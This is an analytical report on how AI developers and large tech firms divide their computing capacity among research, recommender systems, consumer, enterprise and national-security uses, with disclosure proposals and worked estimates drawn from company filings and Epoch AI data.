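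The 52% is the middle of a range from 33% to 80%. Epoch AI chose the range by judgement and calls it "vibe-sy". Most of Meta's remaining compute supports its core business, especially its recommender systems. Core business used between about 340,000 and 1.15 million H100e, with a median of about 830,000, which is more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet.

In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business. This leaves recommenders' share of AI spending uncertain, because core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Meta's capital spending goes to AI and 51% of the total goes to core business. The 30% that is not AI counts as core business, so recommenders receive only 21% of all capital spending, or 30% of AI spending. If core business took 75% of the total, which would also fit Meta's statement, recommenders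 would receive 64% of AI spending.

Other evidence on how much compute recommender systems use is informal. In mid-2025, industry commentators on a podcast estimated in passing that recommender systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

The best evidence for the laboratory's share of Meta's compute is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built in late 2024 and said it would use to train frontier models. The cluster was about 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time. However, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI guesses that recommender teams did not share the cluster. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, promised Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) the most compute per researcher in the industry, but nobody can calculate a total from this without knowing whom Meta counts as a researcher.

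SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to MSL. MSL's share of the whole fleet also depends on how much compute it had before. Epoch AI's medians put Meta's running fleet at 562,000 H100e at the end of 2024, of which 248,000 went to frontier AI. If MSL started with those 248,000 and received half of the growth in 2025, it had about 48% of the fleet at the end of that year. But SemiAnalysis assigns it only a very small share of Meta's compute in 2024. If that share was close to zero and no older chips were moved between teams, MSL would have had about 34% at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the interval.

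### Who does a recommender system serve?

Even if Meta published the exact split, the compute used for recommenders would still need a category, and choosing one is difficult when the same system serves both users and advertisers. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on Alphabet's second-quarter call that Google's search advertising relies on a "dual prediction", which aims to be useful to the person searching and valuable to the advertiser (AllMind AI, *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

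When someone searches for hiking boots, the search engine's advertising system has to estimate both whether a shop's advertisement would help that person and how much the visit would be worth to the shop. This work counts as consumer compute if classified by who receives the result, enterprise compute if classified by who pays, and internal use under Gertz and Kilcrease's categories.

The best classification depends on why someone wants the figure. A regulator concerned about what teenagers see would probably count recommenders as consumer compute. A government planning for a shortage might care more about how much of this compute a company could pause.

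Some parts are easier to classify. A model that ranks friends' posts serves the people reading them, although Meta also benefits when they stay longer and see more ads. Meta credits AI recommendations with increasing usage and revenue in 2025. Compute for tools that advertisers choose to use is closer to enterprise use. Schindler said half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max, which helps them reach people through Google's new AI search features.

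The boundary between recommenders and frontier AI is also becoming less clear. On the first-quarter call, Schindler said that Google was deploying Gemini across its entire advertising infrastructure, including the software that sets advertisers' bids. Epoch AI counts running DeepMind's models as DeepMind compute, but tries to exclude advertising systems as core business. These rules conflict when Gemini helps choose an advertisement. The type of model doesn't reliably separate the two categories either, because Meta's recommenders are large transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs.

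It seems best to report recommendation and advertising separately from the other categories, and to separate posts from advertisements where a company can. Otherwise, on Epoch AI's medians, the choice of category would determine where nearly half of Meta's running compute is counted.

### Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX

An outsider can estimate how Amazon's compute is divided by subtracting the use of a large known customer, Anthropic. Epoch AI reports that Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using about 58% of the chips. That would leave roughly 580,000 chips, or 380,000 H100e, for Amazon's other customers, its own products and its research.

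The subtraction does not show how Amazon divided those remaining chips among the three, and it leaves out Amazon's Nvidia chips. It also does not classify Anthropic's share by end use.

The visible part of Microsoft's compute is what runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate for this is a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, which would be about 440,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This could include a software company's calls to a model through Microsoft's cloud and an office worker's use of a Microsoft product. Epoch AI does not divide the estimate further, and it covers only part of what Microsoft does with its chips.

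SpaceX gave more detail in the prospectus for its share sale. In 2025, its "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by $1.44 billion under R&D and by $412 million under cost of revenue, which covers the services it provides. R&D accounted for 78% of the increase. This is evidence that research grew faster than services, but it does not show that research used 78% of SpaceX's compute. The figures appear to combine rented computing with networking and buildings, and they exclude a $1.67 billion increase in GPU depreciation. SpaceX's AI segment also includes the social network X.

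### Why accounts do not show chip-hours

An analyst who used revenue to estimate Google Cloud's share of Alphabet's machine-learning compute would have underestimated it by a factor of two or three. Cloud brought in 16% of Alphabet's revenue in the last quarter of 2025, just before Ashkenazi said that it would receive about half of the company's machine-learning compute. By the third quarter of 2026, Cloud's share of revenue had risen to 24%, based on the figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026).

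Advertising earns Google a lot of money relative to the computing it uses, while Cloud sells computing directly. Cloud's revenue also includes services that need few AI chips and, since 2026, sales of TPUs that leave Google's fleet for customers' own data centres. Alphabet reports most of DeepMind's research under Alphabet-level activities, not under Cloud or Google Services, the segment that includes Search and YouTube.

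Capital spending shows how much capacity a company is adding, but it is a poor guide to who uses that capacity in a given month. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly on technical infrastructure, of which about 60% went to servers and 40% to data centres and networking. Alphabet said its 2026 spending would support DeepMind's models, Google Services, Cloud customers and newer businesses, but did not say how much each would receive. A building may last 40 years or more, and Google can move its servers to different work long before they wear out.

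Google's latest TPUs come in two versions, one for training and one for inference (running finished models). If outsiders could in future count each version, they could better estimate the balance between training and inference. They would still not know whether the inference served businesses, consumers or Google's own programmers.

Ashkenazi said on the first-quarter call that Alphabet divides infrastructure costs between Cloud and Google Services according to consumption, so it must measure how much each one uses, at least well enough for its accounts. The published results combine those costs with salaries, energy and other expenses, so outsiders cannot recover the measurements. Even Alphabet's own records might break down usage only by business unit, without showing what each unit's customers used the computing for.

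### What a standard disclosure would have to specify

Google's allocation changes during the year. In the March transcript, Ashkenazi stressed the value of moving TPU capacity to where the company needs it, and said Alphabet tracks demand very frequently to decide whether to reallocate. An analyst on the first-quarter call recalled Pichai saying on a podcast that almost every week he looked at how Google was deploying its compute. The same chips could serve Search during the day and run DeepMind's experiments at night. An annual average would hide this pattern, and a snapshot on 31 December could fall in an unusual week.

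Companies would also need a common definition of frontier AI, because without one, two companies with identical fleets could accurately report different shares. Epoch AI has no general rule for which uses count as frontier AI and is unsure about models that generate images or video. It also does not know how much of DeepMind's work supports Google's ordinary products.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. Competitors could use a detailed breakdown to work out how much capacity a laboratory has for its next model. They are clearly interested in such figures, since OpenAI gave its own investors an estimate of Anthropic's capacity. But Ashkenazi disclosed Cloud's approximate share for the year ahead. Rounded percentages published a few months late would probably reveal little that a competitor could use, and they would still be far more precise than an interval of 32% to 67%.

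A standard disclosure would have to specify at least the following:

- **Unit and period:** chip-hours over a full quarter, adjusted for the speed of each chip.
- **Fleet:** all the chips a company owns, leases or rents, including its own designs, with capacity rented to others on a separate line. Otherwise Google and Meta could both count the chips that Meta rents from Google.
- **Idle time:** whether the figures cover the capacity reserved for a use or only the hours when the chips were working.
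- **Categories:** R&D, internal use, and recommendation and advertising, followed by services for consumers, businesses and government, with national security separate from other government use.
- **Mixed jobs:** one rule for cases such as Gemini choosing an advertisement, and a restatement of earlier figures whenever the rule changes.

Google could fill in many of these lines from its own records. It could report the customer and the hours for the chips it rents to Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to report the end use.

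## Dividing a developer's compute between consumers and businesses

OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of how customers use their models but publish little about how much compute each kind of customer needs. Outsiders mostly estimate the split from revenue, because companies report it. Some developers also release counts of messages or tokens. Inference compute, counted in chip-hours spent answering each group of users, would measure the split more directly, but only the developer or its cloud provider could record it. None of these measures covers R&D, which uses about half or more of a leading developer's compute.

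### How much compute serves customers at all

OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, unlike in 2024. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 the company spent $1.8 billion on inference, or 26% of its $6.8 billion compute bill, and the other $5 billion on R&D. For 2025, Epoch AI used a projection of about $9 billion for R&D, or 55% of that year's $16.3 billion. Its later figure of around $8 billion would make the share 49%. In an analysis of GPT-5's finances, Epoch AI assumed that only 40% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, so inference's share may be about ten percentage points below half.

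Epoch AI based its 2025 figures for Anthropic on press reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training models. It estimated inference spending from the reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A 40% margin on $4.5 billion of revenue leaves $2.7 billion in costs, which Epoch AI treats as inference compute. R&D therefore made up 60% of the total. The December 2025 reports gave the company's projections for the year, so the final numbers may differ slightly.

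Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on 26 October. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, or $2.38 billion of $8.95 billion. Free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, about 7%. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

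| Developer and period | R&D | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% | Reported spending |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 49–55% | 45–51% | Reported and projected spending |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | Reported training cost and gross margin |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% | Prospectus, with an estimate for free access |

The table shows shares of spending. If a developer runs its experiments on cheaper chips than it uses for its products, R&D's share of chip-hours is larger than its share of spending.

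Anthropic's serving share fell during a period when its revenue grew 14-fold, because its total compute spending almost quadrupled while the cost of serving customers rose by a factor of 2.3. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had, so weak demand does not explain the fall. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), the company manages its chips as a single pool and assigns capacity where it is most productive. The split between research and customers is therefore partly a management decision and could change quickly.

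The R&D figure for 2026 also includes computing that most engineers would call inference. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The chips do much the same work when Claude writes code for a bank's programmers, but in this case the user is Anthropic.

### What revenue shares can show

In August 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The split had been about 60% consumer and 40% enterprise at the start of the year, and OpenAI had not expected the two to be equal until the end of 2026. In October, Friar described the business as roughly evenly split (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar Sees Cybersecurity As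 Potential 'Big Driver' Of Business*). A month later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that enterprise had become the company's largest source of revenue in the third quarter, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. All three statements are consistent with an enterprise share slightly above half.

Such figures go out of date quickly. In July, OpenAI's enterprise revenue grew by 32% and its consumer revenue by 20%. If the two were equal at the end of that month, enterprise's share was about 48% a month earlier. In May, Gertz and Kilcrease cited a forecast of a 40% enterprise share by 2030, but OpenAI had already reached that level in January.

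Anthropic reports its revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% came from charges based on use and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. These are not enterprise and consumer shares, because Anthropic also sells subscriptions to teams of employees, and a company that pays by use may be running an app for the public. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that both individuals and enterprises pay for Claude Code.

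Customer size is somewhat firmer evidence. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. Hardly any individuals spend that much on a chatbot, so organisations supplied at least about three-quarters of revenue. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid about $230 each on average. That is close to the price of a year's Pro subscription at $20 a month, but some of these customers are presumably freelancers and small firms.

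Revenue does not translate directly into compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 88 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. A year later, it spent 15 cents. Applying the 2025 ratio to 2026 would have overestimated the cost of serving customers about sixfold. Epoch AI's GPT-5 analysis took a similar shortcut. It assigned part of OpenAI's annual inference spending to the months when GPT-5 was the main model, in proportion to those months' revenue. This is reasonable when no better data exists, but it assumes that each dollar of revenue took the same amount of compute all year.

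The ratio can also differ between customers in the same month. A monthly Pro subscription costs as much as a million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model at the metered rate. Ignoring the cost of input, a subscriber who generates 2 million tokens pays half as much per token as a metered business, while one who generates 100,000 pays ten times as much.

Free users may have accounted for up to a fifth of the compute Anthropic used to serve people outside the company in the first half of 2026. The proportion is probably higher at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers by the third quarter, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which means more than a billion people used it each week without paying. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, so some free users bring in revenue, but businesses pay it.

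Some consumer products also need a lot of computing for each request. Gertz and Kilcrease cite Sora, OpenAI's video-generation app, which failed because its compute cost more than the app could earn. A revenue table would have made Sora look like a minor use of OpenAI's chips.

OpenAI's revenue has the opposite problem on the enterprise side, because it no longer includes anything from business use through Microsoft.

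### Counting messages and tokens

Counting messages properly accounts for free users, but it gives a recipe request the same weight as an afternoon of programming. Suppose a developer's models answer 99 short questions with 500 tokens each and complete one programming task that takes 50,000 tokens. The questions are 99% of the requests but slightly less than half of the tokens. If the programming task also runs on a larger model that needs three times as much compute per token, it uses about 75% of the compute.

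A task of 50,000 tokens is not unusually long. An agent may read a company's code, edit several files, run tests and check the results, calling the model separately for each step. Sacra describes a biology project at Anthropic in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or roughly 220,000 tokens per agent.

In OpenAI's research on its European Union customers, as summarised by Asianet Newsable, Codex and ChatGPT Work, the company's agents for longer tasks, produced more than half of the output tokens among the enterprise customers sampled. Weekly users of these agents at small and medium-sized EU businesses had increased 8.1-fold since May.

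The research counted only output tokens, not input tokens. Agents often process far more input than they produce as output, so their share of all tokens may be higher than their share of output tokens. The sample did not include consumers, and it may not represent businesses elsewhere well. When OpenAI ranked firms worldwide by output tokens per active user, EU firms made up only 10% of the top tenth.

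Even a complete token count must be weighted before it can be used to estimate compute. A model can process a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, which generally takes more chip time per token. Anthropic charges five times as much per output token as per input token on each of its main models, and discounts input that a customer reuses. A million output tokens cost $10 on Sonnet 5.5 and $50 on Fable 5.1.

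Weighting tokens by these prices would probably be better than treating all tokens alike, but prices also reflect what customers are willing to pay. Sacra notes that OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models and ranks them by tokens processed, cautions that token volume does not directly correspond to requests, users or spending.

Message and token counts don't show whether someone is using AI for work. Emarketer, a market research firm, found that more than 60% of people in the United States who use AI say they use it for work (MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*). This shows that work use is common, but not what share of the tokens used by consumer accounts is for an employer. The survey counts someone who asks one work question a month the same as someone who writes software all day, and it combines people whose employer supplies an account with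 people who use their own.

A developer could estimate the split more accurately by having software classify a sample of conversations as work or private. It would need to weight each conversation by the computing used, because otherwise a long programming task would count the same as a request for a recipe. The sample would also need to include business accounts, because employees use them for private questions too. However, business customers may not allow the developer to analyse their conversations.

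### Measuring the computing itself

A developer could measure the split directly by recording how long its chips spend on each request and adding up the time by type of account. This would avoid the problems caused by differences in price and message length, and it would count free users properly.

A chip usually handles requests from many users at once, so the developer still has to choose how to divide its time among them, perhaps by tokens or by the memory each request occupies. The developer also has to decide how to classify spare capacity. If chips sit idle overnight until office workers return in the morning, the idle hours arguably belong to enterprise use. That argument is weaker if consumers use the same chips in the evening.

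Anthropic must already make some of these choices, because its accounts separate the cost of serving customers from research. Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute. Its larger customers are also becoming harder to sort by product. More than half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its own apps in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

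Without Anthropic's own measurements, an outsider can make only a fragile estimate from the available figures. Dividing the 27% of compute that served paying customers in proportion to revenue (79% metered use, 21% subscriptions) gives about 21% of all compute for metered use and 6% for subscriptions. If subscribers use twice as much compute per dollar as metered customers, their share rises to 9% and metered use falls to 18%. The revenue split covers nine months and the compute figure only six, which adds further error. Even with perfect data, this method would divide compute by payment plan rather than between consumers and businesses.

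### Where to put the R&D

A hypothetical developer that has solved all these measurement problems has 1,000 units of compute. It uses 500 for R&D, 300 for consumers, 180 for enterprises and 20 for government. Consumers bring in 35% of its revenue, enterprises 60% and government 5%. To divide all of the developer's compute among the three groups of users, an analyst has to assign the 500 units of R&D to one or more of those groups.

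| Treatment of R&D | R&D | Consumer | Enterprise | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| Spread in proportion to inference | – | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Spread in proportion to revenue | – | 47.5% | 48% | 4.5% |

Dividing R&D compute in proportion to inference gives consumers another 300 units, because they use 300 of the 500 inference units. Dividing it in proportion to revenue gives consumers only 175 more and enterprises 300 more, which makes enterprise the largest category even though the chips do the same work.

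With government fixed at 5% of revenue, consumers and enterprises tie in the ranking when enterprises bring in 59.5%. A shift of half a percentage point can therefore change which group appears to be the developer's main user. At OpenAI, the enterprise share may have moved by more than two points in July alone.

The general formula shows when the choice of rule matters most. Let *R* be the share of compute used for R&D, *m* a category's share of inference and *w* the share of R&D assigned to it. The category's share of all compute is:

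(1 − *R*) × *m* + *R* × *w*

Spreading by inference sets *w* equal to *m*. Spreading by revenue instead changes a category's result by *R* times its revenue share minus its inference share. For enterprises in the example, the change is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.36), or 12 percentage points. With the same customers, it would be 16 points at a developer that used two-thirds of its compute for R&D, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

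More precise measurement would not settle which rule is right, because both groups rely on the same R&D compute and no experiment can determine each group's share. If the developer stopped serving consumers, it would probably still train much the same model for businesses, and if it stopped serving businesses, it would still need a model for consumers. Dropping either group would therefore save little R&D compute, while dropping both would remove the reason for nearly all of it.

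Some R&D has an identifiable market. A developer might train a model on programming tasks mainly to win business customers, and could record that purpose. But subscribers would probably use the same model for hobbies, and the training might also improve its performance on other tasks.

R&D compute is also hard to divide because developers spend it before they know who will use the new model, and those users may differ from the previous model's. When Epoch AI compares R&D spending with released models, it matches the spending to models that came out one quarter later. A developer could similarly wait to see who uses the new model, but its R&D figures would then be late and would need revising as customers changed.

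Each rule also has its own weakness. The revenue rule would move R&D compute into the enterprise category if the developer raised prices for businesses and they kept buying. The inference rule would assign a large share of R&D compute to a free video app that used a lot of chips, even if the developer had built it in a few weeks from an existing model.

The best way to allocate R&D compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A government planning to suspend consumer services in an emergency should use the 30% figure, which counts R&D separately, because the suspension would not by itself free the chips used for research. A researcher estimating the energy behind ordinary people's use of AI might want to include a share of training, and dividing training in proportion to inference seems fair. An investor who wants to know which customers pay for the research would prefer to divide it by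 revenue. All three can do their own calculations if the developer publishes R&D separately, along with the inference and revenue shares.

### The bank's chatbot

Even with R&D counted separately, the developer still has to define who counts as a consumer. The compute that runs a bank's public chatbot is enterprise compute if classified by who pays for it, but consumer compute if classified by the person it serves.

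Suppose 60 of the 180 enterprise units in the invented developer's fleet run chatbots and apps that businesses offer to the public. If inference is classified by who pays, consumers account for 60% and enterprises for 36%. If it is classified by who is served, the shares are 72% and 24%. The enterprise share changes as much as it does between the two rules for R&D.

The payer is easier to identify because a contract or invoice usually names it, and an auditor can check that record without reading any conversations. But the developer may not issue the invoice. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came from sales for which cloud companies billed the customer directly, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

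Classifying by payer also puts the same activity in different categories. When a student asks Claude about algebra through a personal subscription, the use is consumer. If the student asks the same question through a tutoring company's app that runs on Claude, the use is enterprise. Free use has no payer, unless advertisers count as one. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that let companies deploy AI agents to talk to prospective customers, so a person who opens a consumer chatbot may be speaking to a business's agent.

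Classifying by the person served would treat the two students alike. It would also suit a regulator concerned with misleading advice or the protection of children, since the risk to the student hardly depends on who pays. But the developer often cannot tell who is being served, because a student's request arrives through the tutoring company's software and may look much like one from an employee testing the product. The tutoring company would have to state whether its service is open to the public.

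Many business jobs have no obvious end user. For example, a bank might use a model overnight to check thousands of loan applications. This is enterprise use under either rule because the bank's staff receive the results, but the applicants may care much more about these checks than about the chatbot.

A developer could record both the payer and the person served instead of choosing between them. One field would give the type of paying customer, and another would show whether members of the public use the service directly. The bank's chatbot would then be "enterprise, public-facing", while its programmers' tools and loan checks would both be "enterprise, internal". A regulator who wanted to protect loan applicants would therefore need to ask separately whether a model helps to make decisions about people who never use it.

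## Counting compute used for national security

AI companies publish enough revenue and usage data for outsiders to try to estimate how compute is split between businesses and consumers. Armed forces and intelligence services publish almost nothing comparable, and no government appears to release a total for the compute its forces and services use. The public figures for the United States measure four different things.

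| What the figure covers | Newest public figure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities reserved for classified work | No total | Unknown |
| Government regions of commercial clouds | Nearly 1.3 GW of new Amazon capacity | Announced |
| Ordinary commercial capacity bought for defence | More than 1.3 million active users of GenAI.mil | In use |
| Capacity the state could claim in an emergency | None | Recommended in a 2025 plan |

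Announced capacity is what a company has promised to install. Built capacity is the chips that have power and can run jobs, and used capacity is the part of it that is running jobs. Most of the large figures for government AI are for announced capacity. The rows of the table overlap, because a commercial chip that serves defence staff today is also one the state could claim in an emergency.

### Facilities reserved for classified work

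Most public evidence about agencies' own classified machines is indirect. In June 2026, Amazon offered credits of up to $1 billion, available until October 2030, for moving US intelligence work to its cloud. Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026) reports that many of the agencies' workloads had not yet moved, although Amazon was their longest-standing cloud partner. Defence contractors had to maintain separate infrastructure on their own premises for classified programmes. Cloud companies' figures therefore leave out an unknown amount of classified computing. It is also unclear how much of this computing involves AI, though CIA analysts already use language models to translate material and speed up repetitive tasks.

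The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, is more open about its supercomputers. In 2025, NVIDIA announced seven new systems at two of the department's sites, Argonne and Los Alamos. One of them, Solstice, is to have 100,000 Blackwell chips. If each chip is as fast as a GB200, Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100e, slightly less than Colossus 1.

Solstice's stated mission covers security, science and energy, so only part of its compute belongs under national security. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that the US national laboratories use large GPU clusters for traditional supercomputing as well as AI. A weapons simulation at Los Alamos could therefore count as national security compute but not as AI compute.

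The White House expected to need more secure sites. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) recommended new technical standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It set no target for the number or capacity of these data centres.

### Government regions of commercial clouds

Amazon has run separate cloud regions for the US government since 2011. *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* (heise online) describes three kinds: GovCloud for sensitive but unclassified work, Secret for classified information and Top Secret for the most sensitive data. Physical and software barriers separate all three from Amazon's commercial cloud.

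The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified data. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, IL6 covers information classified up to secret, and IL7 supports highly restricted data. The levels describe how sensitive the data is, which is a poor guide to a job's purpose, since a personnel file may need more protection than a public satellite image that an officer uses to plan a strike.

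The largest public figure for government regions comes from Amazon, which announced that it would invest up to $50 billion and add nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity across all three kinds of region. Construction was due to begin in 2026. If the 1.3 GW refers to IT power, it would support roughly 1 to 1.6 million H100e at the efficiencies estimated earlier for Trainium2 and GB200 chips. That is about as much as Anthropic's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

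Only part of the new capacity would serve national security. Amazon's examples of uses include drug discovery, energy and healthcare research, and its customers include more than 11,000 government agencies. The company has not said how it will divide the capacity between classified and unclassified regions.

A narrower announcement followed in August 2026, when Amazon and Nvidia said they planned to install 100,000 GPUs for US government work at IL6 and above. Amazon also planned to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs across its worldwide cloud in 2027 and 2028. The classified GPUs would be about 5% of the total whether or not the 2 million include them. Amazon gave no delivery date for the 100,000 GPUs and did not say whether they are part of the 1.3 GW announced earlier, so adding the two announcements together could count the same GPUs twice.

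Amazon now lets approved defence contractors run their own classified work in the Secret cloud regions that the Pentagon uses, and Northrop Grumman was the first to do so, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. This work would probably count as national security use, but counting only government customers would leave it out. The cloud figures could also rise without any increase in classified computing, because some of the jobs that contractors move to these regions previously ran on their own machines.

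Other companies publish less useful numbers. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle has 10 cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers. A region may contain a few hundred AI chips or many thousands, so the number of regions is a poor measure of capacity.

### Eight agreements and an unknown number of chips

In May 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection, a startup that makes open models, to run their AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Oracle joined soon after. The department expected the systems to help combine data and support decisions in military operations, uses much closer to the core of national security than drafting a contract.

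The agreements are weak evidence of new capacity. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in March, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft had worked with the military in classified environments for years, and it was unclear whether the new terms changed much for them. Federal News Network could not establish when the models would become available or how the department would use them. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to a question about the financial terms, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). Without a price, an analyst cannot make even a rough estimate like the one Epoch AI made from OpenAI's cloud spending.

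### Ordinary commercial capacity

The best evidence of actual use comes from GenAI.mil, although it is about people rather than chips. The Pentagon offers the service to more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. On 31 August 2026, it added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini, all cleared for IL5. Vincent reports that the ChatGPT version is meant for unclassified work with many documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can use it to fill in travel forms.

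This use probably takes little compute compared with consumer use. ChatGPT has roughly 900 weekly users for every active user that Nextgov reported for GenAI.mil. If the average GenAI.mil user needed ten times as much compute as the average ChatGPT user, GenAI.mil would need only about 1% as much as ChatGPT. This comparison would no longer hold if the Pentagon began to run large numbers of agents, because a few thousand agents working all day could use more compute than a million people asking occasional questions.

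GenAI.mil may also move between categories. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to extend the service to IL6 and IL7. Some of its work would then run on classified networks, under the same name and perhaps for the same users.

Contract values are another rough measure. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to open its $9 billion cloud arrangement to companies beyond the four largest providers. The arrangement sets terms under which military bodies can place orders, so the $9 billion is not a record of spending. The orders can also include storage and software that need no AI chips. Even the full $9 billion would only about equal what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

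### Why dedicated facilities give neither a minimum nor a maximum

Analysts cannot determine how much compute serves national security from the capacity of classified data centres and government cloud regions alone. Some of that capacity sits idle or serves civilian agencies. Defence staff also use shared commercial clouds, where companies train models before adapting them for defence.

Suppose a government region has 1 million H100e. Jobs keep 60% of it busy on average, and half of those jobs serve military or intelligence missions, so the region contributes 300,000 H100e. Defence use of shared clouds adds 100,000, and the analyst assigns another 200,000 from the developers' training, for a total of 600,000. Using the region's capacity as the estimate would overstate this total by 400,000, even though half of the national security compute lies outside the region. If civilian use of the region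 were low enough and the assigned share of training large enough, the same method would give a figure that was too low.

Training is probably the largest use of compute that a count of buildings leaves out. An analyst would include a share of it when estimating how much computing the Pentagon depends on, but not when identifying which chips the Pentagon could lose in an attack on its own sites.

Secrecy makes an upper bound even harder to find than a central estimate. The roughly 6 to 10 million H100e outside the five leading developers could include secret military clusters, but this figure is not an upper bound because those developers also serve defence. The only safe upper bound is the world's entire AI compute, which is too high to be useful.

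Power requirements make some claims about hidden compute implausible. A single secret site with a million H100e would need more than 800 MW for its computing equipment, even with GB200s, plus power for cooling. Electricity companies and neighbours would probably notice it. However, an intelligence service could spread the same work across many ordinary data centres, where the building and power supply wouldn't show what the compute was used for. Some AI laws also exempt national security, so regulators may not collect figures on this use.

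### Why "sovereign AI" is a misleading proxy

"Sovereign AI" projects backed by non-US governments made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but this share is not a reliable measure of military compute outside the United States. Companies own most of these projects, and Epoch AI notes that the category overlaps with smaller cloud providers. A government-backed cluster might serve only local startups and universities.

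The category also excludes the US armed forces by definition, and it misses foreign military work that runs on an ordinary commercial cloud. The 15% is therefore neither a low nor a high estimate of military use. Similarly, the "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers purchases by companies in mainland China and does not imply that the Chinese state owns the chips.

### Computing that a state could claim in an emergency

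A government's own clusters might have less total capacity than the commercial clusters it could call on during a war. The AI Action Plan recommended that the Defense Department make agreements with cloud providers and other operators to "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency". The plan does not grant that access itself, although Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* described it as doing so. The agreements would still have to specify how much capacity the department could take, how quickly, and who would pay.

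By November 2026, no such agreement appeared to be public, although the department could have signed one confidentially. The May 2026 agreements are about running AI on classified networks, and their published descriptions do not mention emergency priority. Amazon presented its 1.3 GW as support for the Action Plan, but new capacity for government customers does not by itself give them a right to displace other customers.

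The US government might not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, gives the president broad powers over supplies that matter to national defence. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, analysed how these powers could apply to GPUs. Under Title I, the president can require a company to fulfil a contract or order for national defence before its other contracts. Dodge lists two conditions:

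- The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence.
- The government must have no other way to meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

President Biden used the act during the baby formula shortage of 2022, so its reach extends well beyond weapons.

Dodge was writing about buying chips for a public cloud. The wording about contracts and orders could plausibly cover rented computing too. The Pentagon would order a certain number of chip-hours, and the provider would run those jobs before other customers' jobs. Congress has to renew these powers periodically, so an official would need to check that they were still in force.

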